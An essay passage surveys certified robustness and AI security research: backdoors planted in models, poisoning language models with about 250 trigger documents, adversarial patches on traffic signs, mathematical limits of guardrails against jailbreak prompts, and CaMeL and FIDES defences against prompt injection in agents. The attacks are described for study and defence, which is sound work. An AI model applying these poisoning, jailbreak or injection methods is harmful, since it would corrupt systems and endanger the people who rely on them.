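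"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes its results as a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. If a robust training method has an undetectable backdoor, a supplier can deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish that model from the robust one. However, a valid certificate rules out any backdoor that changes the input by less than the certified radius. If buyers can compute such certificates themselves, as they can for Lipschitz networks, the certificates would distinguish the two models, so the training method cannot have an undetectable backdoor within that radius. The danger is greatest for buyers who can only test and inspect the model.

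### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detecting backdoors, the aim of the US intelligence community's TrojAI programme, may therefore be impossible in some cases. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) replied that detection may not be necessary. They compare removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

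The starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, as a clock does with hours, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The inputs to all three calculations are effectively random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct sum, and we never need to know which inputs were faulty.

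A defender can treat a backdoored model in a similar way if the true answers follow a simple pattern. The defender runs the model on random inputs whose correct answers together determine the answer for the input of interest. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so an attacker who corrupted most of the answers would make the model visibly inaccurate. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it uses inputs close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without reducing average accuracy.

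The proofs assume nothing about the supplier's model except that it is accurate, which the buyer can measure. They also assume that the true labels are close to a linear, polynomial or "Fourier-heavy" function; the Fourier-heavy family includes shallow decision trees. The same paper shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for recognising photographs or writing text, so the method does not yet apply to those tasks.

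### What 250 documents can do

Large language models train on documents from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of malicious documents, even as models and their training data grow. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount.

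Researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

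The backdoor in the main experiment was simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that companies apply before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. An attacker's documents also have to get into the training set, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies how much planted text survives web crawling and filtering. However, other models or attacks may need fewer than 250 documents. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues proved in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and two-layer ReLU networks.

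No existing certificate covers 250 poisoned documents in the initial training of a large language model. Voting could do so in principle, but the winning answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models. If the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens were divided among 501 models, each would get about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. All 501 models would also have to agree. If the votes split as in the lorry example, the defender would need nearly 1,400 models of about 9 million parameters each. Training 501 full-size models would take about 130 trillion tokens.

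Fine-tuning a language model with a billion parameters can be certified against poisoned data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of such a model, fine-tuned each copy on its share, and had the copies vote on the output. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the vote select a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, the vote took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

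Longer answers are harder to certify, because changing one word affects all the words after it. In a separate experiment with 20 models, the best method guaranteed only about the first eight tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and barely one token on average against nine. The vote did much better against an actual attack. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data, far more than the guarantees for 20 models cover, voting reduced the attack's highest success rate from 49% to under 6%.

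These certificates assume that the model was uncorrupted before fine-tuning. All 500 copies in the tool-use experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in that model by 250 web documents could appear in every copy. The copies could then vote unanimously for the attacker's answer.

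## Does a certificate make a deployed system secure?

A certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same for input changes within a stated limit, but not that the answer is right or that a real attacker will stay within that limit. Most criticism of certified robustness concerns one of these two gaps.

### When the input may already be altered

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security". Researchers usually describe a certified radius as a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is accurate in their experiments, where they know that the input is clean and what its correct label is. A deployed model receives inputs of unknown origin, so the radius only guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same within that distance. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that it lies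 well inside the region the model labels "speed limit", the altered picture can also be certified, and the nearest input with a different prediction may be one that the model labels correctly.

The definition of an adversarial example has the same ambiguity. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) consider a model that misclassifies an input but correctly classifies a close neighbour. The original input then looks like an adversarial example of its neighbour.

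The constant classifier from the first section shows that a classifier can have a certified radius for every input and still usually be wrong. In the version that Cullen and colleagues describe, a smoothed classifier gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. With ten equally common classes, the classifier is right only 10% of the time.

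A certificate is more informative if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose attackers can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of more than 0.5. The original must lie within that radius of it, so the model gives both images the same class. The certificate cannot show whether someone altered the image, but it proves that any alteration within the limit did not change the model's answer. An attacker can therefore produce a certified error only by moving the image at least as far as the certified radius, or by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the class stays constant under these conditions, so their objection is mainly to how people describe certificates and does not invalidate the proofs.

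They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip any region that provably contains no change of class. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution matters mostly against attackers who can only send queries, since anyone who has the whole model can compute the radius themselves.

### Attackers who ignore the norm

The other gap is harder to close with better wording. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make altered inputs indistinguishable from the originals, but found no compelling example. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped make small changes a standard research problem in 2014. The 2018 paper explains that he and his 2014 co-authors meant it as a toy problem that was easy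 to measure, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones, though by 2018 they mostly had not.

Real attackers tend to have more freedom than certificates assume. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or add a thick border to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate either. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over.

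Gilmer and colleagues used this freedom to attack the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood every known attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, typically succeeded within six tries and used no information about the network.

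An attacker may only need to submit ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which the paper calls a test set attack. On CIFAR-10, this takes about 19 images on average against the undefended network on RobustBench, but only two or three against the network certified for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, because that network is much less accurate. Goodfellow disagreed with this part of the argument because he thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can produce one reliably on demand. The better model then depends on how many of the inputs come from attackers. In one comparison, an adversarially trained model was worth its extra errors on ordinary images only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

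### A sticker on a traffic sign

Traffic signs are the usual example of a physical attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Results were more mixed in a broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues attached printed patches to stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to hide them from four popular car models. They designed the patches on public sign-recognition models and knew nothing about the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks, but some attacks worked every time on a particular car and sign.

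One likely reason for the failures is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Memory makes fake signs more effective, since a single false detection is enough. A fake sign with an independent 10% chance of being detected at each of ten moments would succeed 65% of the time. The car's security can therefore be much better or much worse than its classifier's accuracy suggests.

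No common norm describes a sticker well. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a standard ImageNet picture and contains 3,072 color values. If each changes by half its range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while the smoothed ImageNet networks described earlier certify radii of 1 to 3. An ℓ∞ limit would have to span the full range from black to white, which would allow the attacker to replace the entire picture. A limit on the number of changed pixels fits better, but it would let the attacker scatter them anywhere. Researchers therefore define the threat as an attacker who controls every pixel inside one square, placed anywhere in the picture, and none outside it.

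### How masking defeats a patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence for this threat model that works with any image classifier. The defence blanks out one square of the picture at a time, in 36 positions. The squares are large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the whole patch. For a 32-pixel patch, each square is 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the picture.

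If the classifier gives all 36 versions the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If not, it takes each version whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask in every position. If one of these versions keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues check every pair of masks on the clean picture, which makes 666 combinations including each mask paired with itself. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser give a wrong answer:

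- One mask hides the whole patch and so produces the correct label, which means that the 36 versions cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label fails in the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- If a wrong label has the majority, the version with the patch hidden is in the minority. Its correct label survives every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns it.

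The proof holds whatever the patch shows, so it covers fading ink, glare on the sticker and an odd viewing angle, as long as the sticker's image fits inside the assumed square and the rest of the picture is unchanged.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser has 83.9% accuracy on unattacked images, less than one point below the same classifier without the defence. Certificates for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes reduce accuracy far more. A patch leaves most of the image intact, and a good classifier can usually recognise an object when part of it is covered.

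Traffic signs are an exception, because a mask over the middle can hide the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of German signs with a normally trained network. Training the network on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra emphasis on the centre, raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. The proof did not have to change, because it holds for any classifier.

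| Images | Attacker's patch | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | One square, 2.4% of the picture | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | Any rectangle of up to 1% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet | Two squares of 1% each | 83.8% | 45.8% |
| German signs, normal training | One square, 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| German signs, training with masks | One square, 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

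The figures for rectangles and pairs of patches come from 500 images, and those for signs come from 2,000. The defender has to guess the patch's size in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too small. If a sign 60 cm across just fills the image, a square patch covering 2.4% of the image is about 9 cm wide. The certificate does not cover a larger sticker or a poster over the whole sign.

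Saxena and colleagues also attacked the signs with patches added digitally to the pictures. The defended network with the new training was 85.7% accurate under this attack, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary undefended network. They designed the patches to fool the undefended network, so patches aimed at the defence could lower the defended network's accuracy further. The certified accuracy of 60.0% holds against both kinds of patch.

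### Certifying the picture that arrives

PatchCleanser certifies clean test images with known labels. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual picture in use, which is the case that worries Cullen and colleagues. Running the same check on an incoming picture does not solve the problem. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the mask that hides the patch changes the label back, so the labels differ and the check fails. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this always happens when an attack changes the classifier's answer on a picture that PatchCleanser could certify when clean. The defence may still return the correct label, but the operator gets no certificate.

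MRCert fixes this with up to four masks. The clean original differs from the attacked picture only inside the patch, so pasting a second patch over the first could restore it. A certificate that covers every possible second patch therefore covers the original too. MRCert searches for a mask after which the label stays the same whichever three more masks it adds. If it finds one, the answer is provably the same as for the clean picture, provided the attacker used only one patch of the assumed size.

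Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. Of the pictures on which the attack fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1%, and for 24.8% when the patches were 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none in either case. MRCert's extra masks lower its certified accuracy on clean pictures, which is 39.5% against a 32-pixel patch, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. MRCert can also certify a wrong answer if the classifier was wrong about the clean picture. Even so, it shows that a mathematical guarantee can partly answer the objection about altered inputs, at least for this kind of attack.

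### Lighting, rotation and object detection

Velasquez and colleagues argue that designers of practical systems must prove robustness using measures suited to the application. For photographs, these might measure how similar two pictures look to a person. Simulated fog, rain and snow would need new measures.

Distance between pixel values is a poor guide to such changes. If a picture 224 pixels high is black on the left and white on the right, moving it sideways by one pixel changes one column from black to white. A person would hardly notice, but the ℓ2 length of the change is about 26. Raising every pixel value in an ImageNet picture by a tenth of its range gives an ℓ2 length of about 39. Both lengths are far larger than the radii that researchers can certify.

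However, some of these changes depend on only one number, such as the amount of added brightness or the angle of rotation. As brightness increases uniformly, the picture moves along a straight line, at least until some pixels reach pure white. A program can trace a ReLU network's output along this line and find exactly where its answer changes. Rotation moves the picture along a curve, because the program has to compute each new pixel from several old ones. A verifier must then enclose the curve in many small regions and check them all. Both proofs would cover only the idealised change. They would not cover a shadow across half a sign, which changes the brightness unevenly, or fog, which has no agreed formula.

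Cars also have to find a sign before they can classify it. An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, so an attacker can hide an object, invent one, change its label or shift its box. In 2020, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed certifying a box by running the detector on many noisy copies of the picture and taking the median of each coordinate. If an attacker can change the picture by no more than the noise's standard deviation, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original values. This bound is too loose to be useful if the noisy results vary widely.

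Lipschitz networks, whose layers limit how much a change in the input can grow, do not yet offer certificates for detection. *LipSSD* (2026) tests a detector of this kind under attack. On street scenes, its score for correctly finding and labelling objects fell from 76.8 to 65.3 under the most damaging attack, while an ordinary detector's score fell from 79.8 to 20.9. On runway images, the Lipschitz detector's score fell from 94.8 to 20.3 and the ordinary detector's from 95.1 to 1.6. The street-scene results are encouraging, but they are only measurements and do not certify the detector.

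### Using a certificate as one premise

A certificate does offer partial protection, since it rules out a whole family of attacks at once. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent. They point to a similar worry about differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published data reveal about individuals, whose guarantees can end up being used as advertising. The danger is plausible but unmeasured, and they give no example of an organisation that dropped other protections because it had certificates.

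A system can also use certificates to decide when to abstain, for instance by passing an uncertified picture to a person. Cullen and colleagues claim that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. A missing certificate may mean only that the proof method was too weak, but it can still be a sensible reason for a second look. However, abstaining can produce many false alarms. If MRCert abstained whenever it could not certify an ImageNet picture against a 32-pixel patch, it might reject as many as 60% of clean pictures.

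A defence that only has to raise an alarm is easier to certify than one that has to recover the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for such a detector, against a patch covering 2% of the image. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose. This may be acceptable at a gate with a guard, but Xiang and colleagues note that a driverless car has nobody to take over.

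The objections of Gilmer and colleagues and of Velasquez and colleagues remain even if everyone describes certificates perfectly. Both concern the set of changes that a proof covers. No proof can establish that attackers will stay inside that set, so judging whether they will requires knowledge of the system and its surroundings. Cullen and colleagues therefore suggest treating a certificate as one part of an organisation's wider risk management, alongside human operators, other screening and continuous monitoring.

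For a traffic sign, such an argument might have four premises: road crews notice and remove stickers wider than 9 cm, smaller stickers cannot change the classifier's answer, the classifier is correct on a clean sign, and the car behaves safely if the classifier is wrong. Only the premise about smaller stickers is a theorem, and Saxena and colleagues could prove it for 60% of their test signs. The car's designers would need other protection for the remaining 40%.

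## Can anything be guaranteed for language models and agents?

Certificates for images carry over poorly to language models because text can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel can be made slightly brighter. An attacker can only add, remove or replace whole characters or tokens, and adding one moves everything after it. The number of these changes is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that an attacker trying to get past a model's safeguards need not be subtle, and can add more text than the original request contains.

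Language models also differ from classifiers in their outputs. A certificate for a CIFAR-10 classifier concerns a choice among ten classes, whereas a 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible forms. Many of these are equally good, so a guarantee needs to show that the reply is harmless rather than that it stays the same. Proving this would require an exact definition of harm, which nobody has. Attention also lacks a useful Lipschitz constant, as explained earlier.

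### The argument from Gödel

Companies surround their models with guardrails, which are rules, filters and training meant to block forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, with mechanical rules of proof, leaves some true statements unprovable.

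Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the complexity of a string, meaning the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a very short program, but most random strings have none much shorter than themselves. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the result by supposing that the standard axioms of mathematics had a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost every string of 6,000 bits would then have a complexity above 5,000, but no one could prove this from the axioms for any particular string.

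Applied to prompts, the proof has four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since a forbidden prompt can always be longer.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first success and output that x.
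4. This program consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to store (20 bits if n is a million). For large n the program is far shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the proof it found. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement, although infinitely many are true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST's June 2026 release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, even states that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules.

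I don't think this follows. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output x, not about whether x is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so all four steps apply, yet a program that searches for the word blocks them all. The conclusion may still be true of the policies people care about, but it needs a different proof.

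Vassilev also gives a version for real models, whose context windows limit the length of a prompt. A complete list of the forbidden prompts would then be an exact filter, so no theorem can rule one out in principle. Gödel's argument does not apply here, but nobody could build the list, because a window of a million tokens allows about 10 to the power 5 million prompts.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above some level of complexity. The proof has a similar gap, because it shows only that a verifier cannot prove the combined claim that a behaviour follows the policy and has no short description. Proving just that the behaviour follows the policy may be easy.

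### Which policies a filter can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a sounder limit. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly reports whether a given text breaks the policy. If a model can produce every possible text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A program that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, given an exact filter, a program can decide whether any text breaks the policy by searching for a prompt that produces the text and then running the filter on the prompt and text.

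A program can enforce a ban on certain phrases without error, but many policies about the effects of a text are undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every text correctly. For example, a policy might ban code that deletes the user's files when it runs. Code that performs a long calculation and then deletes the files does harm only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will finish. Every filter for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts, so a filter that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

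These errors may be rare in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate, and a filter could be wrong only on texts that nobody would ever write. They also show that exact enforcement is possible in principle when outputs have a maximum length.

Their most useful result concerns monitors, which watch a program while it runs. A monitor can wait and stop the program just before it deletes a file, so it does not have to predict whether the calculation will finish. A monitor that sees and can block every action can exactly enforce a ban on any listed set of actions.

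### Behaviours that keep some probability

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) study the model itself, without a filter. They treat it as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, and the ill-behaved part has a small weight α before any prompt is entered. They assume that the ill-behaved part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that text from the two parts differs enough that each sentence gives, on average, at least β of evidence about which part produced it.

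Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved part, to within ε on a scale from −1 to 1. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

A prompt shifts the weights of the two parts much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If β is 10, one sentence can multiply the odds by about 22,000, so a tiny starting weight gives little protection. With ε = 0.1 and a weight of one in a billion, the formula gives a prompt length of 2.4 sentences. Making the behaviour another billion times rarer raises this only to 4.5. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the prompt the attacker needs.

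The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, and nobody knows how well real models fit its assumptions. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, so they used specially trained copies instead. In a test on disagreeable attitudes, the model's behaviour changed within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

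They also found that β was about five times larger in the version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback than in the version without that training. If this holds generally, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. They leave this as a conjecture.

### Existence and difficulty

A proof that some prompt defeats a guardrail does not show that an attacker can find it, just as a bank account can be secure even though a password that opens it exists. Vassilev notes that his own proof does not tell attackers how to find such a prompt. Wolf and colleagues come closer to doing so, since they bound the prompt's length and produced working examples. But they worked with an open model, so their experiment does not show how hard the search is for someone who can only send messages.

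Attacks are better evidence that the search is often feasible. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that added 20 tokens to harmful requests and reduced the share that GPT-3.5 handled safely to as little as 16%.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their main result assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it. It also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The filter fails because it lacks the time the model has to work out what a prompt means.

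The best-known time-lock puzzles depend on factoring large numbers being hard, which is the least secure of the assumptions discussed earlier. Ball and colleagues have other versions of their result that rely on safer assumptions and cover every efficient filter, but in these the model must in effect cooperate with the attacker. They acknowledge that the models they construct may be contrived. Their result rules out only a filter that works for every possible model, so a company might still have a good filter for its own model.

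### Certificates for text

Guarantees for text usually replace the perturbation norm with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Even a limit of one edit allows about 24,000 variants of a 200-character message written in a 60-character alphabet, and a limit of two allows hundreds of millions.

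Interval bounds work for images but fail for text. They need inputs of a fixed length, and if any character may change, the box around the possible inputs contains every text of that length. Earlier methods therefore restricted the attacker, for example to swapping words for listed synonyms. Randomised smoothing can handle insertions and deletions, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

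Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead bounded how much one edit can change a classifier's margin. If the margin is 1.7 and one edit can change it by at most 0.8, the answer is certified against two edits. Levenshtein distance is defined only for text, so inside the network they used a related distance between sequences of vectors and multiplied the layers' bounds, as is done for images. On a set of news articles, their method certified correct answers against one edit for 38.80% of texts and against two edits for 13.93%. It ran at least 10,000 times faster than existing methods, but it covers only small convolutional classifiers, and its guarantee usually does not extend to three typos.

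Kumar and colleagues got much stronger numbers by certifying a narrower claim. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The method checks the full prompt, then checks it again with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises the original as harmful. The argument resembles the one for PatchCleanser, where one of the masks must hide the whole patch.

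The certified share of harmful requests is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests that nobody has altered. This was 92% when Llama 2 served as the filter and 100% for a small classifier trained for the task. The method raises the risk of false alarms, because a safe prompt passes only if the filter classifies all 21 versions as safe. In tests, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier.

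The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker has more freedom. For a 100-token prompt, allowing for one block of up to 20 added tokens anywhere takes up to about 2,000 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered, even three of them take 166,751 checks, and 20 would take about 7 × 10²⁰.

A larger weakness is that the certificate covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request instead, there is nothing to erase, and the filter may not recognise the new wording. The 92% and 100% are also measurements of the filter on one collection of harmful requests. The proof shows that adding tokens, up to the limit, cannot make the result worse.

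### Limiting what an agent can do

Agents are language models that use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. They are particularly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Designers can accept that the model may be fooled and limit what the agent can do if it is.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) limits what instructions hidden in a document can make an agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. One model, the planner, sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary software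 runs the program. Instructions hidden in the notes might corrupt the summary, but they cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished it without seeing the notes.

This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the agent can take only the actions in a plan that depends solely on the user's request and other trusted information. It holds even if the second model is completely fooled. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from, and before each action it can check a rule, such as a ban on emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it. The software is a monitor in the sense of Amer and colleagues. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, with the aim of verifying plans before they run.

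*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner work step by step. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Once the planner has read untrusted text, FIDES treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted too and blocks consequential actions that the policy forbids in that state. To block fewer actions, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner where it can. If the planner needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

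Both designs trust the user. They protect someone whose agent reads a hostile email, but they don't stop a user from asking for harmful text. Planted data can also still do some damage. It can lead to a false summary that misleads the reader, and if the plan contains a choice ("if the invoice is correct, pay it"), it can determine which branch the agent takes.

The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a team of agents that reads untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity even if every member has it. One agent may include text it has read in a request that the next agent treats as trusted. Their system, multi-CaMeL, restores the guarantee for the team by sending instructions and data separately and rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

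### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, with 949 attacks per model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
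| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Much of the loss probably occurs because the planner has to write code to handle results it has never seen.

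For the strongest models, a company would give up about 14 percentage points of completed work to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. The benefit may be larger than this suggests, because the attacks in this test were not designed against these models. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large red-teaming exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Whether the guarantee is worth the lost work depends on how much damage one successful attack could do, so a bank might accept the loss for payments but not for drafting letters.

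How much usefulness an agent loses for security also depends on its design. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. Hiding data reduced its usefulness by only 6.3%, which Costa and colleagues measured with the policy checks off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent under the same policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The simple agent reads everything, so the policies block it more often.

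Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out all the likely situations in advance. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. The guarantee is also weaker. A rule about sending email is easy to state, but a click at a given point on the screen could do many different things, so it is hard to specify which clicks to forbid. The many branches also give false data more chances to steer the agent, and the defences that Foerster and colleagues tested against this come without proofs.

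### Raising the attacker's cost

None of these methods guarantees that a chatbot will refuse a cleverly worded harmful request. Vassilev advises developers to keep looking for prompts that get past the guardrails before attackers find them, update the guardrails against each new one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding a new weakness require more resources than attackers have.

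This is good advice whether or not the argument from Gödel works, because the record of successful attacks supports it. But the attacker's cost is hard to judge. NIST warns that a weakness found in one company's system is usually soon exploited in others that share it. If finding a weakness costs $100,000 and it can be used against 1,000 companies, the attacker spends only $100 per company.

If a rule depends on what a text means or does, Amer and colleagues recommend that people writing requirements replace "the system must never produce this" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker.

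## What did DARPA's GARD programme attempt, and what did it deliver?

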